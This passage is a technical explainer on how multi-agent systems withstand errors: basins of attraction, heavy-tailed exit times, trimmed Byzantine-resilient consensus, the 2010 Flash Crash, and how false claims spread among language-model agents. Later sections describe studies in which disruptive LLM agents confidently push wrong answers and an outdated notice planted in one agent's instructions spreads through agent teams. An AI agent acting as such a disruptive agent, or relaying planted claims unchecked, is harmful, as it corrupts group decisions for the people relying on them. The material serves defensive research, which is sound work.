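Many loops pull the state back only from within a limited distance. Suppose a deviation grows by a fifth every round on its own, and the agents can correct it by at most one unit per round:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 1

The agents choose u = −0.7x while this stays within the limit, so small deviations halve every round. Beyond |x| = 1.43, they can reduce the deviation by only 1 per round while growth adds 0.2|x|, so it shrinks only if |x| is below 5. The interval between −5 and 5 is the basin of attraction of the equilibrium at zero, the set of states from which the undisturbed loop returns to it. A deviation of 4.9 takes 20 rounds to shrink to the range where the agents can halve it, while one of 5.1 grows to 8.8 after 20 rounds and 152 after 40.

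Local stability tests do not reveal the size of the basin. A tester who nudges the loop by up to 4 units will see it recover every time. Lowering the correction limit from 1 to 0.1 per round would shrink the basin from ±5 to ±0.5, but the spectral radius at the equilibrium would still be 0.5. The basin's half-width is the correction limit divided by the growth rate, here 1/0.2 = 5. A more forceful rule within the same limit doesn't widen the basin, but slower growth does. At 5% growth per round, the half-width would be 20.

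Errors that are harmless on their own can together keep the loop from recovering. A single error of 3 is well inside the basin. If a second error of 3 follows one round later, the deviation reaches 5.6, and if it follows two rounds later, the deviation reaches 5.1. The loop never recovers in either case. If the second error comes three rounds later, the deviation reaches only 4.5 and the loop returns to zero.

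Silva and Hsieh (2023), in *Local Input-to-State Stability for Consensus in the Presence of Intermittent Communication*, estimate such a basin for groups of agents when corrections are limited and links appear and disappear at random. They cite proofs that no rule with limited corrections can bring a linear system back from every state if its deviations grow exponentially on their own. Their method computes two regions, one inside the other. Agents that start in the inner region stay in the outer one as long as the squared size of the disturbances, summed over time, stays within a limit. Without disturbances, agents that start in the inner region always reach agreement.

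The inner region is usually only part of the basin, because the exact basin is hard to compute even for a single system. An energy budget is also hard to meet when errors are rare but extreme, since an error of 100 that lasts a tenth of a time unit uses as much energy as an error of 1 that lasts 1,000 units. Both regions describe only the differences between agents. The agents correct only these differences, so they can agree perfectly while drifting away together.

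### Exit times

If errors have no maximum size, one of them, or a run of them, will eventually push the state out of its basin. The tail of their distribution determines how long this takes. Wang and Rhee (2026), in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, study loops of the form

x(t+1) = x(t) + η a(x(t)) + η Z(t+1),

where a is the pull towards the equilibrium, Z is a random error and η is the learning rate. Lowering η weakens the pull and the errors alike. But errors partly cancel over many rounds and pulls don't, so the noise matters less at lower rates.

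If a(x) = −x, the basin ends at ±1, and the errors are normal with variance 1, the state spreads around zero with a variance of about η/2. The probability of finding it near the edge is then proportional to exp(−1/η), and the exit time grows roughly like exp(1/η). If the errors instead follow a power law with tail index α, a single error larger than 1/η is enough to push the state from zero out of the basin. The probability of such an error is of order η^α, so the exit time grows only like (1/η)^α.

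| Learning rate η | Order of the exit time in rounds, normal errors | Order of the exit time in rounds, power-law errors with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 500 million | 90 |
| 0.01 | 10⁴³ | 1,000 |

The system also leaves its regime differently under light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. With light tails, many small errors happen to push the same way and carry the state gradually to the edge. With heavy tails, a single jump covers nearly all the distance, and everything else looks normal until then. Wang and Rhee (2024), in *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, call the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle. A monitor that watches for a steady drift towards the edge can therefore warn of a gradual exit, but probably not of a sudden one.

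Stronger correction is a good defence only against light-tailed errors. Doubling the pull in the example changes exp(1/η) to exp(2/η), which squares the exit time. For power-law errors, doubling the pull leaves the order of the exit time unchanged, because a single jump can take the system past the edge before the pull can act. Widening the basin helps in both cases, but it helps more against normal errors. Doubling the width changes exp(1/η) to exp(4/η) for normal errors, but multiplies the exit time by only 2.8 for power-law errors with α = 1.5.

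### What clipping buys

Clipping shortens any step longer than b to length b. If b is 0.6 and the edge is 1 away, no single error can push the state out, but two can. Wang and Rhee prove that the exit time is then of order

(1/η)^(1 + J(α − 1)),

where J is the distance from the equilibrium to the nearest edge divided by b, rounded up. With α = 1.5 and η = 0.01, the order is 10³ rounds for J = 1, 10⁴ for J = 2 and 10⁵ for J = 3.

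Counting rare events explains the formula. At these values, an error large enough to matter arrives about once in 1,000 rounds. The pull takes about 1/η = 100 rounds to undo the resulting jump. If an exit needs two jumps, a second large error has to arrive within that time, which has about a one in ten chance. Each further jump required makes an exit ten times rarer. In general, the factor per jump is (1/η)^(α−1), which is small when α is close to 1. At α = 1.2, it would be only 2.5.

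Because J is a whole number, lowering b adds protection only when it raises J. Lowering b from 0.9 to 0.51 leaves J at 2, but lowering it further to 0.49 raises J to 3. Under light tails, clipping does not change the order of the exit time, because the small steps that lead to an exit are already shorter than b.

As η falls, the exit time also approaches an exponential distribution. In that limit, a group that has stayed in its basin for 10,000 rounds is as likely to leave in the next 100 as one that has just settled there, and about one group in ten leaves within a tenth of the average exit time.

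The theorem requires errors that have mean zero and a tail index above 1 and that can be large in every direction, though their distribution may vary smoothly with the state. The pull must point downhill on some smooth function, and without errors the state must stay in the basin and return to the equilibrium. In one dimension, the remaining technical conditions hold for almost every threshold b. The exceptions are thresholds that divide the distance to the edge of the basin exactly.

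With several variables, J equals the rounded-up ratio if the pull never moves a state in the basin further from the equilibrium. Otherwise, between jumps, the pull can carry the state closer to an edge of the basin, so fewer jumps may be enough.

Wang and Rhee tested the result in a simulation with α = 1.2 and an edge 0.64 from the equilibrium. Average exit times over 20 runs followed the predicted orders, but the order alone predicts the actual time poorly. At η = 0.001 and b = 0.28, where J is 3, the formula gives about 63,000 steps, yet the simulation reached its limit of 50 million. This is probably mainly because the simulation scaled the errors down to a tenth, which makes each large jump about 16 times rarer and three of them about 4,000 times rarer. A designer can use the formula to compare thresholds but needs the constant factor to know how long a group will last.

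Applying the theorem to a group means treating all the agents' parameters as one list that takes one step per round. The condition on the pull then holds if the agents share an objective, but not in the hiding game, where their updates partly circle the equilibrium. Clipping must also apply to the joint step. If ten agents each clip their own steps at 0.4, a fault that hits all of them in the same round can move the joint state by 0.4 × √10, or about 1.26. One jump can then reach an edge one unit away in that direction, whereas a joint threshold of 0.4 would make it take three (J = 3).

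When a system has several basins and the learning rate is low, a clipped process spends almost all its time in the widest basins, while an unclipped one divides its time among all the basins. Width here means the number of jumps needed to escape. Wang and Rhee prove this result in a companion paper.

### Rare mistakes and conventions

Game theorists found a similar rule for groups in 1993. H. Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied agents that usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally make a mistake. A convention is stochastically stable if the group still spends a positive share of its time in it as mistakes become very rare. With two conventions, the stochastically stable one takes more mistakes to leave than the other.

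Suppose eleven agents choose between two message formats, A and B. In every round, each agent exchanges messages with all ten others. Two agents that both use A earn 2 each, two that both use B earn 1 each, and two that use different formats earn nothing. Each agent expects the others to repeat their last choices, so it prefers A if at least four of the ten used it. If everyone uses B, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to move the group to A, but moving it back to B takes eight.

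If each agent errs independently in 1% of rounds, four or more agents err in the same round about once in 320,000 rounds, and eight or more about once in 6 × 10¹³. The group can start in B and stay there for a long time, but over a very long run it spends almost all its time in A.

The selected convention can have a lower payoff than the alternative. Suppose two agents who both use A get 4 each, an agent who uses A alone gets nothing, and an agent who uses B always gets 3. Three mistakes are now enough to move the system from A to B, while moving it back takes nine. Rare mistakes therefore favour B, the safer choice, although everyone would get more if they all used A.

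The predicted convention may also take far too long to appear. With 101 agents and the original payoffs, the group leaves B only if 34 agents make a mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 10⁴¹ rounds. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that change can be much faster when agents interact only with a few neighbours. If the eleven agents sit in a ring, each prefers A as soon as one of its two neighbours uses it. A single mistaken choice of A then spreads to the whole ring. At a 1% error rate, the first such mistake occurs after about ten rounds.

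The assumption that mistakes are independent is the most doubtful one for software agents, which may run the same model or receive the same faulty update. If a shared fault occurs once in 10,000 rounds and makes all eleven agents choose the opposite of what they intended, a single fault is enough to move the group out of either convention, and the difference between four mistakes and eight no longer matters. The group then spends about 51% of its time in A. If the fault always makes the agents choose B, the group spends about 97% of its time in B.

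The rate of mistakes can also depend on the convention in use. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that suitable differences in these rates can select any of the conventions. If agents erred once in a million rounds while using B but still erred in 1% of rounds while using A, the group would spend nearly all its time in B. Counting mistakes is therefore a reasonable way to predict which regime will last only after someone has checked how often errors coincide and whether they are equally common in every regime.

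### Shock size and network density

When a system responds in proportion to an error, doubling the error doubles every consequence, so the network that better withstands a small error also better withstands a large one. When each agent can absorb only a limited amount, this ranking can reverse as the error grows. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved this in 2015 for banks that owe one another money.

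In a simplified example, ten firms each have a reserve of 10, and one of them suffers a loss. If a firm's losses exceed its reserve, it fails and passes the excess in equal parts to the firms it is linked to (in the ring, only to the next firm). The table gives the number of firms that fail.

| Initial loss | Ring | Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | All ten fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
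| 40 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 120 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

When the loss is 80, the first firm passes on 70. Each of the nine others receives 7.8, which it can absorb. When the loss is 120, each of the nine receives 12.2 and fails. The turning point is 100, the combined reserves of all the firms. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same pattern for banks with large enough debts to one another. When the loss is below a threshold, the fully linked network is the most stable and the ring the least. Above the threshold, the fully linked network is as fragile as the ring, and weakly connected groups are more stable than either.

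Even when losses have heavy tails, full linking can lead to fewer failures on average than separate groups. The last two networks differ only for losses above 50. If losses follow a power law with α = 1.5, about 35% of losses above 50 also exceed 100. Averaged over all losses above 50, 4.2 firms then fail in the fully linked network and 5 in the separate groups. Full linking loses this advantage only when α is below about 1.17. But every firm in the fully linked network fails when the loss exceeds 100, while five firms always survive in the separate groups. Where nobody can restart a network after a total failure, separation is probably worth its higher average number of failures.

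### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, automated trading agents in US stock markets reacted to one another during a large shock. Stock indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes and regained nearly all of it a few minutes later. Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Congress in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that about 15% of stocks fell by 10% or more. Exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades, many of them made at a penny a share or less.

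The joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) begins with investors' worries about European debt and one large order. The CFTC's chairman summarised the report in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* (2010). At around 2:30 p.m. a trader began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index, to hedge about $4.1 billion of shares. The trader used a program that aimed for 9% of the trading volume, with no price limit and no minimum time. The report did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted.

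Other automated traders reacted in two ways. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the market's lowest point but added only about 200 to their holdings. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

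The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices rose from 1,056.75 to 1,097 within three minutes, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. Many individual stocks went through a separate crisis even as the index recovered.

Several features fit the theory. A program that sells a fixed share of volume responds to trading caused by its own sales. If intermediaries resell each contract five times, a program with a 9% target sells at about twice the rate it would without resales. At about ten resales, its selling would not settle at any finite rate. Buyers' capacity was also limited, as in the loop that can correct by only one unit. A pause resembles suspending growth in that loop while correction continues. Three such rounds reduce a deviation of 7, which is outside the basin, to 4, from which the loop can recover.

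The fit is weaker in other respects. The program split the huge order into small sales, so the fall looks more like many pushes in one direction than one heavy-tailed jump, though these pushes were linked reactions and not independent errors. The index also returned close to its earlier level, so the market made a large excursion but did not settle in a new regime. Nobody can tell from one event whether the market would have recovered without the pause.

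The role of the large order is in dispute. CME Group (2010) defended it as a legitimate hedge and noted that it made up less than 9% of volume while it ran and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. More than half of it went through while prices were rising. These figures weaken the volume explanation, because the program was selling below its target share when the feedback should have been strongest. The order could still have contributed, since its earlier sales may have used up the buyers' capacity. The market absorbed the second half while rising, which suggests that its condition mattered more than the size of the sales. However, CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

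Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders kept the same trading pattern when prices fell. This would fit a loop with fixed rules that is stable under ordinary disturbances but fails under a large one.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, give what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left a large seller dependent on buyers in a single market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the stocks whose prices first diverged across trading venues were also the first to crash. In this account, the market was fragile because too few links between markets were working, whereas in Gensler's the links spread the fall. Both accounts may be right, but about different minutes of the crash, since a link that shares out a moderate loss can also transmit a large one.

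In 2015 the US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash through spoofing (placing orders intending to cancel them). Other analysts think it highly unlikely that these orders could have caused the crash.

Large sales also preceded other crashes. Kyle and Obizhaeva list those of 1987 and January 2008 alongside the Flash Crash. Estimating the exit time would require knowing how often orders of the same size are executed without causing a crash, which a list of crashes can't show.

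Within weeks of the crash, exchanges began to pause trading in any large stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes. The effect of a pause depends on when it starts and which agents keep working during it. In the loop with limited correction, a three-round pause lets the system recover from deviations below 8. An error of 100 would need a 96-round pause, and a pause that also stopped the agents that make the corrections would not reduce the deviation.

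## Ignoring messages from faulty agents

Pauses and clipped steps limit how far an error can move a group. Agents can also leave suspicious messages out of their averages. Suppose four agents estimate the same quantity and report 10, 11, 12 and 1,000. The average is about 258, far from the first three estimates. If the agents drop the highest and lowest values first, the average is 11.5.

How well this works depends on why an agent sent 1,000. An honest agent may have made one extreme error, which it will correct as it hears from others. A faulty agent may keep repeating 1,000 to everyone, as a broken sensor would. A Byzantine agent may send 1,000 to one neighbour and −1,000 to another. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

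### Trimmed averaging

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a trimming rule called W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are faulty and repeats four steps every round:

1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. Among the values larger than its own, it drops the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
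3. Among the values smaller than its own, it drops the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It moves to a weighted average of the remaining values and its own, which it never drops.

Suppose all four agents hear one another, with F = 1 and equal weights. If the fourth agent keeps repeating 1,000, the others move from 10, 11 and 12 to 11, 11.5 and 11.5 in one round and eventually converge to 11.5. If the fourth agent is honest and made only one error, the others' estimates change in the same way, while its own falls from 1,000 to 341 in the first round. Its distance from 11.5 shrinks to a third every round and is below 1 after seven rounds. Under plain averaging, all four agents would move to about 258 in the first round and stay there.

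As long as no honest agent has more than F faulty neighbours, the honest agents' values stay within their initial range, here 10 to 12. This holds on any communication graph, even if the faulty agents are Byzantine. An honest agent could keep a value above every honest one only if it had dropped F others at least as large. All F + 1 values would have to come from different faulty neighbours, but the agent has at most F.

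A faulty agent can still influence where in the range the others end up. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with starting values between 0 and 1. One faulty agent drove the others out of this range under plain averaging but not under W-MSR. Under W-MSR, it could still have brought them to any value between 0 and 1 by holding that value constant, because the filter can let moderate values through.

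Even when trimming works, it can shift the value the agents agree on. The three honest agents settled at 11.5, although their average was 11. According to *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022), no resilient algorithm can guarantee agreement on the exact average.

### Robust graphs

Agents that stay within a safe range may still fail to agree. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four. Each agent hears the other three members of its own group and two agents from the other group. One group starts at 10 and the other at 20, and every agent uses F = 2. An agent in the first group hears 10 three times and 20 twice, drops both 20s and stays at 10. The second group stays at 20 for the same reason, so the groups never agree, even though no agent is faulty.

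This graph is well connected by the usual measure, because splitting it requires removing at least five agents. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced another measure. A graph is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The eight-agent graph is not 3-robust, because each agent has only two neighbours in the other group. An agent may drop both of those neighbours' values, so it would need a third outside value to change its own.

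If all eight agents hear one another, the graph is 4-robust. Each agent in the first group then hears 20 four times, drops two of these values and moves to 13.3. The second group moves to 16.7, and the gap between the groups shrinks to a third of its previous size every round.

The full conditions are stricter because faulty agents may occupy the positions that link two groups. A graph is (r, s)-robust if, for any two separate groups, every member of one group has r neighbours outside it, or at least s agents across both groups have r neighbours outside their own group.

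| What up to F faulty agents can do | W-MSR guarantees agreement exactly when | In a fully linked group of n agents |
|---|---|---|
| Send everyone the same wrong value | The graph is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | n > 2F |
| Send neighbours different values | The graph of honest agents alone is (F + 1)-robust | n > 3F |

A (2F + 1)-robust graph is enough in both cases. There can be more than F faulty agents in total, as long as no honest agent has more than F of them as neighbours. The original eight-agent graph fails for F = 2 but can handle one faulty agent that sends everyone the same value. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, verified conditions of this kind for W-MSR with the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

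*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) points out that the gap between connectivity and robustness can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a network has two fully linked groups of 50 agents, and each agent is also linked to one partner in the other group. Splitting this network requires removing 50 agents, but if each agent ignores just the highest and lowest values it receives, that is enough to keep the two groups from ever agreeing.

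Building a robust graph is easier than checking whether a given graph is robust. A designer can start with 2F + 1 fully linked agents and link each new agent to at least 2F + 1 existing ones. For F = 2, a group of 100 agents built this way needs 485 links, compared with 4,950 if every agent is linked to every other. Checking a given graph directly means comparing every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents. There are 3,025 such pairs for eight agents and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for 40.

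If the graph is too sparse, anchors may work better than trimming. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* compares W-MSR, which uses trimming, with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which uses anchors, on a network where every agent has three neighbours and two agents are malicious. Neither method reached the true average, but the anchored agents did better, and their error has a known bound on any graph.

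### More than three agents for every faulty one

The condition n > 3F in the table matches a classical result from 1980, when Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that a fully linked group can guarantee exact agreement despite F Byzantine agents only if it has at least 3F + 1 members. An example with three agents shows how a smaller group can fail. Two honest agents start at 10 and 12, and the third keeps sending 10 to the first and 12 to the second. With F = 1, the first agent drops the 12 it hears from the second, and the second drops the 10 it hears from the first, so neither ever moves. If the third agent had to send both the same value, the two honest agents would agree. The general proof shows that no other rule can fix this problem for three agents unless they have an extra tool such as unforgeable signatures.

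In a network with missing links, agreement also requires the graph to stay connected when any 2F agents are removed. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states both conditions. The eight-agent graph meets them for F = 2, so some algorithm can reach agreement there, although W-MSR cannot. Such algorithms typically relay messages along several routes and require each agent to know more about the network than who its neighbours are.

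### Learning from corrupted messages

Agents in cooperative reinforcement learning can also trim the estimates they receive from one another. Each agent sees only its own reward, and the group exchanges estimates to try to maximise the average reward. Methods that trim these estimates guarantee only that the agents end up near the result they would reach without an attack. Guaranteeing exactly that result is generally impossible if some agents are Byzantine. This is plausible because nobody can distinguish an agent that lies about its private reward from one whose reward really is unusual.

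Two papers from 2026 obtain exact guarantees by assuming a weaker attack, in which all agents are honest and an attacker can alter or drop at most F messages at a time.

- Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action. These values converge to the optimum with probability one, provided that the agents keep trying every action in every state.
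- Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cover actor-critic learners, which adjust a policy while estimating how good it is. If the estimates are linear in fixed features, the learners converge to the same limits as without an attack. The policy reaches a locally stable point, which need not be the best policy.

In both methods, agents pass on what they hear, so each message arrives by several routes. In the actor-critic version with F = 1, for example, one agent's message might reach another directly and through two shared neighbours. The receiver accepts a message if at least two copies are identical, so it still accepts this one if the attacker spoils one of the three copies. Agents with no such route between them correctly reject messages supposedly from each other, because the attacker can forge only one copy.

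This rule also keeps the exchange symmetric, since two agents either both accept or both reject each other's messages. Trimming breaks this symmetry, which biases the average even when trimming removes every false value. Checking whether a graph with n agents has enough routes takes time proportional to n³. Checking r-robustness is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

In a simulation of ten robots that had to form a circle, the new method earned as much reward as learners that were not attacked, for both F = 1 and F = 2. Learners that used trimming earned less. The robots used small neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

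Identical copies of a message show only that it arrived unaltered. A faulty agent that sends 1,000 to everyone would still pass the test. The method protects against unreliable links, but faulty agents still require trimming or some way of checking the content of their messages.

### Can language models reach agreement?

Groups of language-model agents often fail to agree even without a faulty member. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds. Without faulty agents, 41.6% of the 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%, so stronger models might do much better. Merely mentioning in the prompt that faulty agents might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

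When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four disruptive agents to eight honest ones, the success rate fell further. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely ended with an invalid result. The disruptive agents had to send everyone the same message, so the test leaves out the behaviour that makes Byzantine agents hardest to handle, which is sending different messages to different agents.

Trimming greatly helps language models on this kind of task. Anand and Pappas had 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B try to agree on an integer while other agents pushed towards both ends of the scale. With six disruptive agents, the group is within the classical limit (21 agents is more than 3 × 6 = 18), but none of 30 runs succeeded. A program then removed the highest and lowest values before the models saw them, one at each end for every disruptive agent. With this trimming, nearly all runs succeeded,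 even beyond the classical limit. Every run also succeeded when the program removed six values at each end but there were only zero, two or four disruptive agents, so designers don't need to know the exact number of disruptive agents.

This result probably overstates how well the filter works, because the disruptive agents didn't know about it and sent extreme values, which it is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that values within the range of the honest agents' values could get through. On a densely linked but incomplete graph, the agents agreed most of the time without the filter, and adding it helped little.

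W-MSR's guarantee about the range doesn't hold here either, because the program selected what the models read but the models generated the next number themselves. As in Dhayalkar's tests, that number can lie outside the range of what they read, which can't happen under W-MSR. Having the program compute the average too would restore the guarantee for numbers.

Answers in words have no highest or lowest value to drop. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a method in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own. The agent drops up to F of the lowest-scoring answers that score below its own, then revises its answer. In one test, four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol solved problems from the mathematics contest HMMT alongside three agents that gave bad answers with full confidence. The honest agents' accuracy fell from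 100% to 10% with an earlier method that relies on the confidence agents report, but only to 93% with the new method.

Three bad agents among seven exceed the classical limit. The result doesn't contradict that limit, which assumes that agents can't judge a message by its content, because a capable model can check a mathematical answer. But 93% is still worse than a simple vote of the seven before any discussion, which would have been right every time because the four honest agents started with the right answer to every problem.

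### When many agents are wrong together

All these guarantees depend on F, the assumed maximum number of faulty agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the classical guarantees are inapplicable to networks of language-model agents, since a program can do the trimming and the number of faulty agents only has to stay at or below F. But the designer needs a reason to believe that it will, because, as the survey points out, the number can change while a system runs. Compromised agents can infect others, and a tampered component can affect many at once.

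If faults are independent, more than F agents are rarely faulty at once. Suppose each of seven agents is faulty 5% of the time and F is 2. Three or more are then faulty at once in 0.38% of cases. With 31 agents and F = 10, the limit is exceeded only about once in six million cases. Now suppose that one of those five percentage points comes from a flaw in a shared model, which makes all agents fail together. More than F agents are then faulty in 1.2% of cases with seven agents and still in 1% with 31, because adding copies of the same model can't make the shared failure less likely.

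Majority voting also depends on agents erring independently. If agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost always right. If instead all agents give the same answer on half of the questions, still right 70% of the time, and err independently on the rest, a majority of eleven is right 81% of the time, and no number of agents can exceed 85%. Averaging numbers has a similar limit. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 agents is about as accurate as that of three independent ones.

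It is hard to say in general how strongly language models' errors coincide. The shared pull that Probine and colleagues measured is a shared error whenever it points away from the truth. Using models from different companies should help, but Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models still made unanimous errors when they debated.

Faults may also be common. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models for consistency, robustness and the ability to predict their own failures. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, and the leading companies' models had similar scores. Voting depends on whether models fail on the same tasks, which similar scores don't prove.

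### When the outlier is right

Trimming discards extreme values, which can include a correct report from an agent with new information. Suppose four agents believe a warehouse holds 100 parts. Workers remove 60, and one agent counts the shelf and finds 40. With F = 1, the other three drop its report and stay at 100. The agent that counted drops one of the 100s it hears and moves to 80, then 93, and is within one part of 100 after four rounds. Plain averaging would have brought everyone to 85, which is also wrong but closer.

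A larger F protects against more faulty agents but also discards more honest reports of extreme values. If two of five agents find 40, trimming with F = 1 no longer removes both reports, and the group settles at 80. With F = 2, the other three agents would ignore both. No rule based only on the values can do better in every case, because a faulty agent can send the same 40 as an honest one.

Agents therefore need some other evidence, such as the time of each count or a way to check the claim. Scoring answers helps when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in much of mathematics, but it helps less with news that only one agent has seen. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, drop them and stay wrong.

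It is often better to measure again before dropping an outlier. In the warehouse, a second agent can recount the shelf and find either 40 or 100, which tells the group which report to trust. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary count. The second count should use a different scanner, because a broken one could repeat its error.

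## How errors spread among language-model agents

Trimming protects a group as long as no agent has more than F faulty neighbours. But an honest agent that accepts a false claim and repeats it becomes a faulty neighbour, so the number of faulty neighbours can rise while the group is working. Language-model agents are especially vulnerable to this because each one builds on text the others have written.

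### A false claim as an infection

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard model of infectious disease to the spread of errors among agents. The model tracks one false claim through a group, where s_i(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. An agent that reads the output of a neighbour relying on the claim adopts it in that round with probability β, the adoption probability. An agent that relies on the claim drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate.

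If neighbours influence an agent independently, the chance that none of them convinces it is the product of the terms 1 − β s_j(t) over all neighbours j that it reads. This gives

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))].

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. While the claim is still rare, all the s_j are small, and products of small numbers hardly matter. The factor 1 − s_i(t) is then close to 1, and the square bracket is close to β Σ_j s_j(t). Let A be the matrix of the communication graph, with a 1 wherever agent i reads agent j. The equation becomes

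s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ) I + β A] s(t).

If ρ is the spectral radius of A, the spectral radius of the matrix in brackets is 1 − δ + βρ. The claim therefore grows from a small start when

βρ > δ.

In a mesh, where every agent reads every other, ρ is the number of agents minus one. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a mesh of five agents. With four agents, ρ is 3, and if the same values hold, βρ is 1.11, about 44 times δ. When one of the four starts with the claim, the full equation gives an expected share of agents relying on it that rises from 25% to 52%, 76%, 89% and 95% over four rounds and levels off at 97%.

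Better self-correction alone could not prevent this growth, because βρ would exceed δ even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (δ = 1). Making agents more sceptical can work, but at the fitted recovery rate they would have to believe fewer than about one in 120 of the false messages they read (β < 0.0083).

### Why the threshold misses a chain

The fitted values come from a test in which Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one of five agents and recorded over five rounds which agents repeated it. They ran the test 20 times for each network.

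| Network of five agents | Spectral radius ρ | β | δ | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| Star (a hub and four workers) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

The codeword should have faded in the chain according to the threshold, because the chain's βρ is zero and therefore less than δ, but it reached 92% of the agents. A hidden feedback link cannot explain this result, because the paper's appendix shows that each agent reads only its predecessor.

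The threshold describes the very long run. Once the first agent drops the claim, no other agent can convince it again, so the second agent loses its only source and eventually the whole chain forgets. But with a recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent's probability of relying on the claim takes about 138 rounds to halve, and the test lasted five. If only the first agent starts with the claim, the full equation with the fitted values gives a share of agents relying on it that rises from 20% to 38%, 57%, 75% and 93% over the first four rounds. The claim advances by almost one agent per round and passes through the chain long before forgetting matters. The small-gain test also misses this short-run growth, since it certifies one-way chains that greatly enlarge an error as it passes through.

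For a pipeline that handles each task once, the expected number of agents reached is more informative. If each agent believes its predecessor with probability β, an error by the first of n agents reaches on average

1 + β + β² + … + β^(n−1)

agents. With β = 0.92 and four agents, this is about 3.5 agents, or 89%.

The model's good fit is weak evidence that its details are right, because each pair of values was chosen to match only four points on a curve. The fitting procedure also gave every agent the same initial probability of holding the codeword, even in the chain, where the codeword had to start at a particular position. Agents have nothing to refute in a meaningless codeword, so a recovery rate near zero is unsurprising.

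The estimates also vary between data sets. For AutoGen, a framework whose agents form a mesh, one analysis of deliberate attacks gives β = 0.36 and δ = 0.002, and another gives 0.26 and 0.10. With four agents, the ratio βρ/δ is about 540 for the first analysis and 8 for the second. Both are far above one, so it seems safe to conclude that false claims can spread in such a mesh. The size of the ratio means little, and Xie and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, not a calibrated measure of risk.

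### Where the error starts

The same researchers then tested a meaningful claim, an outdated notice about a data source, which they placed in the first agent's instructions. They ran six widely used frameworks on their normal work, with teams of three or four agents. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, which they ran as a one-way pipeline of four agents, an average of 89.2% did. The formula for a single pass gives 89%, but the agreement may be luck, because the value of β used in it came from the codeword test.

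Several teams included a reviewer, which did not reliably stop the notice from spreading. However, the notice was in an agent's instructions, which language models normally follow. The other agents probably had little reason to suspect that it was out of date. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far a claim spreads once an agent accepts it than of how easily agents accept claims.

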